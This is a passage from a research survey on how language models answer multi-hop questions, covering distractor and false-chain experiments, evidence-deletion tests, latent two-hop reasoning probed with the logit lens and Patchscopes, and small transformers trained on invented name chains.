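Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 points with the false chains and 8 with the invented facts. False chains may be a smaller problem for a model that, like Gemini, writes out its reasoning before answering. But these chains may also be easier to reject because Yun and colleagues deliberately gave them relations that differ in meaning from the one in the question, while the chains of Bhuiya and colleagues used terms that are much easier to confuse, such as "home" and "playoff".

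The cause of the larger drop from invented facts is unclear. Familiar facts may have helped the models answer the original questions, even though they were told to use only the passages. The rewriting may also have broken some questions, which would lower every model's score regardless of how it reads the passages.

Longer chains were also harder. GPT-3.5's score fell from 34.80 on two-step questions to 20.49 on four-step ones. But each four-step question also comes with four false chains, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of extra misleading text.

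### Failing to notice evidence and failing to combine it

A model given many distractor passages can answer wrongly for at least two reasons. It may overlook a gold passage, or it may find both facts but fail to combine them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) call these recognition failure and synthesis failure in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, and distinguish the two by telling the model where to look.

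The prompt contains 18 numbered passages, two of them gold. In one condition, it also includes the sentence "The answer is in Document X and Document Y", with the numbers of the gold passages filled in, and an instruction to use those two as the main reference. If the model then correctly answers a question it got wrong without the hint, it was able to combine the facts and had probably failed to find one of them. In another condition, the numbers refer to two irrelevant passages.

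Zhang and colleagues used 1,246 two-step questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a multiple-choice dataset about invented news events. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and varied whether the gold passages were among the first, middle or last six passages.

The position of the gold passages mattered a lot on MuSiQue. Ministral-8B answered 29.71% of the questions correctly with both gold passages at the beginning, 18.67% with both in the middle, and 21.54% with one in each place, which is below the average of the first two scores. Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", because the passage that is harder to notice seems to set the limit. That reading is slightly strong, because if the model had a fixed chance of noticing a passage in each position and needed both, its expected score would be about $\sqrt{29.71 \times 18.67} \approx 23.6\%$, not far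 above the observed score.

Naming the gold passages in the instruction helped most where models did badly. When both gold passages were among the last six, naming them correctly raised MuSiQue scores by 4.83 to 11.49 points, depending on the model, and largely closed the gap with scores when they were at the beginning. The models could evidently combine many pairs of facts that they had been overlooking.

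The gain is an upper limit on recognition failure, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the instruction also cuts the number of passages to consider from 18 to two, which may make them easier to combine. Having fewer passages may also make a shortcut easier, even though the instruction does not reveal the bridge entity, because a model that picks an answer by its type has far fewer candidates to choose from.

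Overlooked passages also account for only a minority of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.28% with all 18 passages and 40.45% with only the two gold ones, so removing every distractor eliminated less than a quarter of its wrong answers. The researchers estimate that a more lenient measure than exact match would add 8 to 15 points, but many failures would remain. So recognition seems to explain most of the effect of position, but most errors have some other cause.

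Systems that search for their own passages show a similar division. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, found that in nearly half of the failures at individual steps, the system had retrieved the passage it needed but did not extract the fact from it. None of the retrieval improvements they tried solved this.

The misleading instruction lowered scores on MuSiQue, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers were about three times as long as usual. On NeoQA, scores held steady or rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the questions. In MuSiQue, a model that misses the first passage lacks the information it needs to find the second, whereas a NeoQA question may require two dates that a model can find separately. This is plausible, but NeoQA also lists the possible answers, which could help a model find the right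 passages whatever the instruction.

### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3-8B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the two modes with the same parameters. In thinking mode, the model did at least as well with 16 distractors as with the gold passages alone, and its accuracy stayed high when the instruction pointed to the wrong passages. However, it generated about six times as much output on NeoQA as it did without thinking.

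They suggest that the distractors prompt the model to check its answer more carefully. A simpler explanation is that writing out the intermediate answer changes the second lookup. Once the model has written "the actress was Shirley Temple", an attention head can match her name to the passage on Temple as easily as it matches the film's title to the first passage. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

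The result does make some shortcuts less likely. A model that chose answers by their type should do worse as the number of candidates grows, and Qwen3-8B did not. It probably didn't answer from memory either, since its scores fell nearly to zero without any passages. But Qwen3-8B is small, and Zhang and colleagues tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost a few points to the false chains in CRiT-QA, so reasoning before answering may not remove the problem entirely.

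### Deleting a required passage

Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B with evidence removed, using the deletion test of Trivedi and colleagues. Without the passage that supplies the bridge entity, the model's F1 on HotpotQA fell from 68.7 to 44.2. Bhuiya and colleagues interpret the remaining 44.2 as evidence that the model uses shortcuts. The size of the drop is approximate because the two scores come from different numbers of questions.

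Shortcut matching probably explains some of the correct answers models give after a needed passage is deleted. But the deleted fact may still appear in another passage, such as the one on the sequel in the Corliss Archer question. The model may also remember the fact from training and use it properly, as Trivedi and colleagues conceded about their own test.

*FondueQA* (Frey, 2026) presents a dataset for studying how models handle misleading and missing passages. Each fact that a question requires appears in exactly one document, so deleting that document removes the fact from the prompt. The dataset is also new, so models are less likely to have memorised its questions than those of HotpotQA.

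Models were better at supplying a missing fact when it concerned a popular entity. Recall from training would explain this, because popular entities appear more often in training data. A shortcut based on answer type would not obviously depend on popularity.

The document that supplies the bridge entity was sometimes more useful than the one that contains the answer. The Corliss Archer question shows how this could happen. A model given only the film passage can read Temple's name and recall that she became Chief of Protocol. With only the passage on Temple, it has to recall the cast of a 1945 comedy, which is probably the less familiar fact. If the film passage improves the answer in this way, the model is not relying solely on a stored link from "Corliss Archer" to "Chief of Protocol".

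Models could also recall a missing fact when Frey asked for it separately, yet fail to use it when the prompt contained only part of the evidence. Plausible competing entities in the remaining text made the problem worse, lowering exact-match scores by up to 15 points. In the running example, suppose the prompt lacks the film passage but contains passages on both Temple and the invented actress Ruth Calloway. A model might name Temple when asked who played Corliss Archer but still answer the full question with Calloway's post.

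The score after a deletion therefore depends partly on the remaining text. If that text contains no competing entity, a model that remembers Temple gives the same answer as one that picks the only office-holder. Adding Calloway as a competing entity can distinguish the two models, but a wrong answer then does not prove that the model lacked the missing fact.

Newer models also fill gaps from memory, even when asked to report only what a text supports. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna classified Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment based on a text that said she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Such answers were triggered mainly by the exact name. Slightly altered names had a marginal effect, and names that shared only the first name or surname had none.

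### Why noticing a gap is not enough

A model could instead reply that the evidence is insufficient. The 25 models in *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) almost never did so when they should have. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises results from Setiawan (2026), who found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A false chain of evidence has no visible gap that would prompt a model to abstain.

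A model that correctly refuses to answer when a passage is missing may still not have followed the chain. Deleting a gold passage usually removes words that also appear in the question, and their absence alone can reveal the deletion. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier only surface information about MuSiQue passages, such as their length and the words they share with the question. The classifier scored 0.922 at distinguishing complete sets of passages from sets that lacked a step, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

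Replacing the bridge entity in the second passage breaks the chain without changing word overlap much. With this change, the classifier's score fell to 0.568. But the replacement adds another clue, since an unexpected name may make the passage look wrong by itself. On HotpotQA, a language model scored 0.997 at telling original sets from broken ones using only the probability of each passage, without reading the passages as a chain.

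Han and colleagues therefore added a version that contains the strange name but keeps the chain intact. For the Corliss Archer question, the versions would look like this:

| Version | Actress in the film passage | Person in the passage on government posts | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Temple | Temple | Intact |
| Broken | Temple | Calloway | Broken |
| Consistent edit | Calloway | Calloway | Intact |

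A system that follows the chain should rate the consistent edit as complete and the broken version as incomplete, while one that only detects editing should rate both as incomplete. On 2,276 HotpotQA questions, five of the six classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity reacted more strongly to the edit than to the broken chain. The results had looked better on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, so a control that works on one dataset may not work on another.

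Those systems judged whether the evidence was complete and did not answer the questions, but the same problem affects any test that counts a refusal to answer after text is deleted as a sign of careful reading.

### Right answers after a failed first step

One test leaves the passages unchanged and asks the sub-questions separately. Bhuiya and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-13B with 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The model answered the full question and both sub-questions correctly for 41.4% of them. For another 10.7%, it got the full question right but at least one sub-question wrong. These make up about a fifth of its correct answers to full questions, and Bhuiya and colleagues count them as signs of shortcuts. In 2021, Tang, Ng and Tung found that this share was close to half for older fine-tuned models.

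The opposite failure was more common. In 25% of cases, the model answered both sub-questions correctly but did not combine the facts, so it got the full question wrong.

The scoring may account for some of the mismatches. Bhuiya and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 exceeded 0.5. Suppose the sub-question asks for the Maineiacs' arena and the model replies "Colisée". The reply contains no wrong words, but it gives only one of the three in "Androscoggin Bank Colisée". Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it counts as wrong even though it identifies the right arena.

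Meng and colleagues provide better evidence about such cases because they first removed the questions that models could answer with a passage missing. A simple one-passage shortcut is therefore unlikely to explain the 7% of Gemma 3 27B's correct English answers that came with a failed first step. The 10.7% figure for Llama-2-13B was measured without removing such questions, so it could include many answers reached by these shortcuts.

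To measure how much each passage mattered, Meng and colleagues used input erasure. They deleted one token $t$ at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer $a$ fell:

$$c_t = P(a \mid \text{all the text}) - P(a \mid \text{the text without } t)$$

They added these values up for each passage. The share belonging to the first passage, $D_1$, is then

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in D_1} c_t}{\sum_{t \in D_1} c_t + \sum_{t \in D_2} c_t}$$

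where $D_2$ is the passage that contains the answer. If the tokens of the film passage had a total effect of 0.2 and those of the Temple passage a total of 0.3, the film passage's share would be 40%. The method can underestimate a passage that repeats itself, because deleting one mention of Temple changes little if another remains.

In most of the language combinations with English questions, the first passage's share was higher when the model failed the first sub-question than when it answered everything correctly. If the model had not been using the first passage, that share should have been lower.

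A model can fail a sub-question for several reasons other than taking a shortcut. The full question contains more clues than its first part, so a model that is unsure who played Corliss Archer might settle on Temple because the other passage shows that she held government posts. The sub-question "Who played Corliss Archer?" lacks that clue. The model may also have enough information about the actress to find the right passage but not enough to name her.

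The multilingual results fit this last possibility. When the questions and passages were both in Chinese, the model failed only the first step in 16% of its correct answers, about half the share for mixed languages. A model may connect an actress's name across two languages more easily than it can write the name in a third form that the scoring accepts. These figures also don't rule out that the model falls back on shortcuts when the text is harder to read.

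Meng and colleagues then inserted distractors between the two gold passages. On questions where the model had failed the first step, distractors on topics similar to the first passage's lowered scores more than unrelated ones. They take this as further evidence that the first passage has a central role, and it probably does. However, such distractors would also confuse a model that used only the first passage's topic and not the bridge entity.

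In the opposite kind of failure, the model had answered both sub-questions but not the full question. For these cases, Meng and colleagues asked the first sub-question, inserted the answer into the second, and presented both results with the full question. Average F1 rose from 7.16 to 39.77. Asking the model to think step by step helped much less. The method needs ready-made sub-questions, so it is a diagnostic rather than a practical method, but it shows that the model often had the facts it needed and failed to connect them by itself.

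A correct sub-answer also does not prove that the model used it to answer the full question. A model that can name Temple when asked may still have answered the full question by looking for the only office-holder. Applying the swap test to questions where the model failed the first step would be more informative, because it could show that the model used the actress's identity even if it could not name her when asked.

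## Questions answered from memory

When a question comes without passages, researchers have no text to delete or edit, so they need other ways to tell latent reasoning from a stored link. They can choose questions for which a stored link is unlikely, or look for the bridge entity inside the network while the model answers.

Choosing the questions is difficult because a model may be able to answer some of them without the intermediate steps. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, the year of the Los Angeles Games, so the answer is the United States. But Johansson is an American actress, and her name presumably appears near "United States" in many documents unrelated to the Olympics. A model could get from her name to the country without using the year or the Games.

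### Questions without a stored link

SOCRATES, a dataset from 2024, contains two-hop questions chosen to make such a skip unlikely. It excludes questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training text, a rule that would also exclude the Johansson question.

They also removed questions that a model could guess from part of the prompt. If the prompt asked only for a country that hosted the Summer Olympics, without mentioning Johansson, the United States would still be the best guess, because it has hosted them most often. A correct answer to the full question would therefore be weak evidence that the model had found 1984.

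In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) took 3,000 questions of two to four steps and searched Wikipedia for paragraphs containing both the first entity and the answer. They found such paragraphs for more than two thirds of the questions. For example, one question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO, and "Twitter" occurred together with the answer, "United States of America", 35,435 times.

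At the other extreme, "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never occurred together. The question that links them asks for the head of state of the country Jerry Rivers is a citizen of. A model is unlikely to have stored a link between the two names, but it might still guess Trump from the words "head of state" alone, which is why SOCRATES needs both filters.

Neither filter is perfect. The first probably removes some questions that models answer properly, because two names can share a paragraph without a model learning a link between them. It can also miss links, because most companies do not release their training text and researchers can search only what is public.

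Inventing the facts avoids this problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. Suppose a model learns in fine-tuning that the invented actress Ruth Calloway was born in Porto, and can then name the river that runs through her birthplace. It has never seen Calloway's name with the Douro, so it must have used something it learned about Porto.

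The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from a short fine-tuning run in a less usable form than real facts, which appear in many documents and wordings during pretraining. SOCRATES uses real facts, which removes that doubt but makes it depend more on its filters.

### Latent composability

A model can fail a two-hop question because it lacks one of the facts, which has nothing to do with combining them. The measure used with SOCRATES, latent composability, therefore counts only questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly:

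$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered correctly, both facts known}}{\text{all two-hop questions with both facts known}}$$

The model has to answer the two-hop question immediately, without writing out any steps. Here is the calculation for two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both single facts known | 400 | 800 |
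| Of those, two-hop question correct | 100 | 120 |
| Two-hop question correct, a single fact unknown | 10 | 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 11% | 15% |
| Latent composability | 25% | 15% |

Model B answers more questions only because it has more facts; Model A is better at combining the facts it has. The measure ignores the 10 and 30 correct answers with a missing fact, which may have come from shortcuts, but it does not remove shortcuts from the other correct answers. A model that knew both single facts and also had a stored link from Johansson to the United States would get full credit for the Johansson question, even if it used only the link. The measure is therefore reliable only when the questions can't be answered through such links.

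On SOCRATES, the best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country but about 5% when it was a year. The same models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. The measure requires models to have the facts, so the low score for years reflects a failure to combine them without writing the year down.

The gap may exist because most texts about a person or landmark mention a country early, while a birth year is one date among many. Another possible reason is that a rough idea of the country is sometimes enough. A model that connects Machu Picchu only with Latin America could still answer that people there speak Spanish, but a model that places Johansson's birth only in the 1980s could not choose between Los Angeles, Moscow and Seoul. If the second reason is right, some of the 80% comes from knowledge vaguer than the bridge entity.

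Tests that leave stored links in place can make a model look much better. Pan and colleagues report that, in one comparison, removing the direct shortcuts reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

### Does the model recall the bridge entity?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which predates SOCRATES. One of their 45,595 prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

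They took the model's vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had no further layers. This conversion is known as the logit lens. The recall score at layer $\ell$ is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name, here "Stevie":

$$\text{recall}_\ell = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^\ell)\, W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

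The matrix $W_U$ is the one the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a choice of words.

To test the first hop, they replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller" and checked whether the score for "Stevie" was higher with the original song. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they instead changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63% and 76%.

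To test the second hop, they nudged the vector in the direction that raises the recall score and checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the three models, so larger models were no better at using the bridge entity, although they were better at recalling it.

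Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues call this moderate evidence of latent reasoning, but it may be weaker. In the smallest model, the tests succeeded on 71% and 64% of prompts at their best layers. If the outcomes were independent, both tests would succeed on about $0.71 \times 0.64 = 45\%$ of prompts, and the highest observed figure was 46%. Stronger recall of Stevie Wonder apparently did not make a prompt more likely to pass the second test.

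The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, each test succeeded on more than 80% of prompts in all three models. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, which fits the later result from SOCRATES.

Both tests also measure only the direction of a change, so a tiny increase in the recall score counts as much as a large one. The model's answer may depend mostly on something else. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they did not filter out questions with stored links.

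### Comparing neurons and editing facts

Ju and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing the neurons a model uses for multi-hop questions with those it uses for the corresponding single-hop questions. These neurons make up the transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between its attention layers, process each token's vector separately, and seem to hold much of what the model has learned. If a model answers a multi-hop question one step at a time, it should rely on many of the neurons that matter for the single-hop questions.

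To find the important neurons, they raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps and estimated how much this contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They then calculated the overlap

$$O = \frac{|N_{\text{single}} \cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|},$$

where $N_{\text{single}}$ and $N_{\text{multi}}$ are the sets of important neurons for the single-hop and multi-hop questions.

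In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the overlap was 3.41% when the first entity and the answer occurred together at most ten times, and 2.89% when they occurred together more often. With written reasoning, the figures were 3.61% and 3.46%. Shortcuts would produce differences in this direction, but the differences are very small, and an overlap of about 3% in every condition suggests that the measure mostly captures something else. Ju and colleagues point out that a question's wording also affects which neurons matter, and that the set for the single-hop questions is about ten times as large.

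The comparison with written reasoning is also imperfect because, once the model has written the intermediate answer, the last step is nearly a single-hop question. We should therefore expect some extra overlap regardless of what the model does when it answers immediately.

Their experiments with knowledge editing, which apply the swap test to memory, are more convincing. Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model's parameters without retraining the whole model. In their example, the model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympics, and an edit changes the host to France. When asked for the host continent, a model that works it out from the country should now answer Europe, while one with a stored link from the Olympics to Asia should still answer Asia.

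They attribute about 20% of the failures after such edits to shortcuts. These failures tended to involve a first entity and answer that often appeared together, and disabling the neurons behind the direct links made the failures less frequent. Most failures had other causes, such as an edit that failed to change even the single fact. So when a first entity and answer often appear together, the model may be using a shortcut, but that does not prove it is.

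### Telling the two apart inside the network

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, sorted their questions before looking for a difference inside the models. A question went into the shortcut group if the model could still answer it with part of the prompt masked. It went into the reasoning group if the model could not answer it with that part masked, had both single facts, and named the bridge entity when it wrote out its steps. With LLaMA-2-7B, 1,878 of 4,728 questions went into the shortcut group and 328 into the reasoning group.

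In one example, a model connects Machu Picchu to Spanish through Peru. In another, the question asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the model goes directly from the tower to Paris without first identifying France.

They first blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the first entity. In both groups, this cut the probability of the predicted answer by 40–50% at the most sensitive layers. Both kinds of answer therefore depend on information stored at the first entity's position, but this test doesn't show what that information contains.

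To find out, they used the logit lens to list the 1,000 most probable tokens at the end of the first entity's name. They then calculated what share of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the bridge entity, and did the same for the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues call this share the attribute rate. For LLaMA-2-7B, the rates were:

| | Reasoning group | Shortcut group |
|---|---|---|
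| Related to the bridge entity | 58% | 5% |
| Related to the answer | 38% | 35% |

Information about the answer was present in both groups, but information about the bridge entity was almost absent when the model could take a shortcut. They turned this into a single number, the attribute rate ratio:

$$\text{ARR} = \log\frac{\text{attribute rate of the bridge entity}}{\text{attribute rate of the answer}}$$

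A positive value indicates reasoning, and a negative value indicates a shortcut. The averages in the table give $\log(58/38) \approx 0.42$ for the reasoning group and $\log(5/35) \approx -1.95$ for the shortcut group. Across eight models, the sign matched the group for 86–92% of questions.

The group labels came from masking and written steps, so this accuracy measures how well two imperfect tests agree. A model's written steps can include France whether or not the model uses France when it answers immediately. The paper's list of probable tokens for "Eiffel Tower" also includes "Seine" and "Lyon", so the network clearly represented something related to France even in the example of a shortcut.

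Two interventions provide better support. In the reasoning group, weakening the tokens related to the bridge entity lowered the probability of the model's answer. The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B to make the first entity and the answer occur together more often, which should create shortcuts. The bridge entity's attribute rate in the reasoning group then fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed.

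The ratio also helps explain why some models fail the swap test. Yang, Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B a false statement about the bridge entity on questions it could already answer. The ratio indicated a shortcut in 77% of cases where the model kept its original answer, compared with 54% where the statement changed its answer. The paper's discussion mixes up these two groups at one point, so the figures here follow its definitions. A stored link would have this effect, because a false statement about the bridge entity would not change the answer of a model that never uses that entity.

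### One hop after another

A model that uses the bridge entity has to find it early enough to look up the second fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when this happens in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question if the model still gave the right answer with part of the prompt missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

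They used a method called Patchscopes, which takes a vector from one prompt and inserts it into another. The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, and the inserted vector replaces the final name on the list. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the vector contained his identity.

In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, researchers could read the bridge entity (John Lennon, in a question about the wife of the performer of "Imagine") at the word "Imagine", or the matching word in other questions, in 49% of correctly answered questions, first at about layer 8 on average. They could read the final answer at the last token in 71%, first at about layer 17. In between, attention heads passed information about the performer to the last token. This order is expected if the model finds Lennon first and then looks up his wife.

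But finding the bridge entity did not guarantee a correct answer. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity almost as often, in 48% of cases, on questions that the same model got wrong despite having both facts. They suggest that the first hop sometimes finishes so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions than on correct ones in four of the six models they tested, but slightly earlier in the other two.

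They tested the idea by back-patching. They recorded a vector at a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run of the same prompt, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. This corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. A failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers hundreds of combinations. Some may have worked by luck, so the range is best read as an upper limit.

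Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, tested LLaMA-2-7B on 568 prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which all three entities are people. The model gave the correct answer (Leopold, in this example) 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (Maria) 42.4% of the time.

A stored link from Mozart to Leopold would not explain the answer "Maria". The model had evidently completed the first hop and then stopped. Yu and colleagues attribute this to word order. A transformer reads from left to right, so its vector at the word "mother" cannot reflect the later word "spouse" and is the same as in the simple question about Mozart's mother. In the failed cases, the last token picked up this vector at about layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers made "Leopold" more likely, but "Maria" even more likely.

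They then added a component that lets layer 6 read the vectors from higher layers, and trained only that component. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison models had received no extra training, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question and not from the new connection.

### Recalling many facts at once

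Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that models take the hops in order. If models did, the bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. They used Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They compared the earliest layer where they could read the first bridge entity (at the first entity's position) with the earliest layer where they could read the final answer (at the last token).

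The answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. They call this layer-order inversion.

In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a four-hop question appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Stricter filtering of noisy readings shrank this gap to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. On two-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. In GPT-J, the only other model tested, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, even on four-hop questions.

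A model has not necessarily worked out an answer that can be read from its early layers. Many of these questions end by asking for a country, a capital or a language, and the model may produce common candidates as soon as it processes such a word. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that common entities can appear in early layers by coincidence, which is why they added the filters.

Their own explanation is that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, at several positions in the prompt, and attention in later layers selects among them. For the question about Lennon's wife, a model might retrieve Lennon at "Imagine" and also weakly favor "Yoko Ono" at the last token before the information about Lennon arrives there. They compare this early preference to intuition.

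The researchers tested whether the early preference matters by replacing the activity at single positions with activity from a run with noise added to the first entity. In GPT-J, damaging early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the answer more than damaging the first entity's position, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the first entity's position mattered much more. The better model therefore seems to depend less on the early preference, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

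### What the accounts predict about shortcuts

If models take the hops in order, a shortcut is a separate route from the first entity to the answer. The bridge entity should be missing when a model takes the shortcut, and removing questions with stored links should leave mostly questions that the model answers through the bridge entity. The attribute rates of 58% and 5% fit this account well.

Liu and colleagues predict that both routes contribute to the same answer. In a simplified form of their equation, the probability of the right answer to a question with $n$ hops is

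$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w\, p^n + (1-w)\, d,$$

where $w$ is the weight of the hop-by-hop route, $p$ is the chance that each hop succeeds, and $d$ is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose $w = 0.6$, $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.5$. With two hops, the first part is 0.38 and the second 0.20, so direct recall supplies about a third of the total. With four hops, the first part falls to 0.25 and direct recall supplies 45%. Shortcuts should therefore matter more on longer questions and in models that are less reliable at each hop.

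On this view, finding John Lennon represented in the network does not prove that the model used him to reach Yoko Ono, because the direct route may have decided the answer. The sharp contrast reported by Yang, Sun and colleagues does not rule this out, because more than half of their questions for LLaMA-2-7B went into neither group, and questions where the model mixes the two routes would probably be among them.

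Back-patching does not settle the question either. Biran and colleagues interpret it as giving the second hop more layers to run in, while Liu and colleagues argue that it strengthens an early preference for the right answer. Activation patching with a different bridge entity would be a better test, as in an experiment that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The hop-by-hop account currently has better support for two-hop questions. The order of layers fits it on average, and so does the tendency to answer "Maria". The evidence against it comes mainly from longer questions, where models of this size are often wrong anyway.

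### Newer models

All of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of 2026. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested larger models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". The models had to answer immediately, and any written reasoning counted as a failure.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
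|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The models probably did not get these scores by recalling stored links between questions and answers. For example, few texts would mention both Tesla's death at 86 and radon, which is element 86. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson, turning a two-hop question into a single hop.

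Many of the bridge entities are numbers, like the years on which the best models scored about 5% in SOCRATES. The two results are not directly comparable, because Greenblatt reports plain accuracy rather than latent composability. But the two measures may differ little for recent models, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% therefore suggests progress on a type of bridge entity that earlier models handled poorly.

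This model's score is less certain than the others because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each reply for the model and rejected any response that contained reasoning. He estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the score.

Listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question also raised the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The numbers add no information but give the model more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17%.

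This result is weak evidence against the idea that models fail because they run out of layers. The extra tokens pass through the same layers as the rest of the prompt, so they do not lengthen the longest chain of computation. They give the model more places to recall facts in parallel, which fits the account of Liu and colleagues better. But they might also give it more chances to complete the first hop in an early layer, so the result does not rule out the hop-by-hop account.

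Models are still far more reliable when they write out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions this way, but it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables of the facts needed for each hop, such as every Nobel Prize winner in physics by year. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions, still without writing any steps. The model can evidently follow a chain internally when it can find each fact by matching the exact words in the prompt. It mainly struggles to recall a fact from its parameters in time to use it for the next hop.

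## How a small transformer learns to follow a two-step chain

When the prompt contains all the facts needed, a model can take both steps by matching names. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that several pretrained models could do this only when the prompt contained nothing else. They then trained a transformer small enough that they could trace how it learns to ignore irrelevant text.

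### Guessing among the end points

Each prompt contains short chains of invented facts. In one chain, the species Varnex is in the genus Gryvus, Gryvus belongs to the family Zephyra, and the model has to complete a sentence about Varnex's family. Other templates cover grandparents, countries, languages and time zones. The researchers then added a second chain of the same kind with different names and shuffled the sentences, keeping each chain's first fact before its second.

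LLaMA-2-7B usually completed the sentence correctly when the prompt contained only one chain. Adding the unrelated chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer on every topic, and made the other chain's end point about as likely as the right answer. This distractor should be easier to reject than the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues, because it starts from a different name. The model could apparently identify the type of name needed, but not which chain it belonged to.

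Three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave similar results with one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did better than LLaMA-2-7B, while OLMo-7B did worse, so pure guessing describes the older LLaMA-2-7B better than it describes the others. Not all newer models fail this way, as the table lookups by Claude Opus 4.5 in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* show.

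### Training on names that keep changing

Guo and colleagues' transformer had three layers with one attention head each. Its training sequences contained only names. Each sequence had five chains in random order, followed by the name that started one of them, and the model had to produce the name at the end of that chain. The researchers drew the names from a vocabulary of 30 and reassigned them for every sequence, so the model could not memorize links between names, and all five end names were the same type of answer. Guessing among them gives 20% accuracy.

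The model learned this guess in about the first 400 training steps. After about step 800, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100% with every random seed tested.

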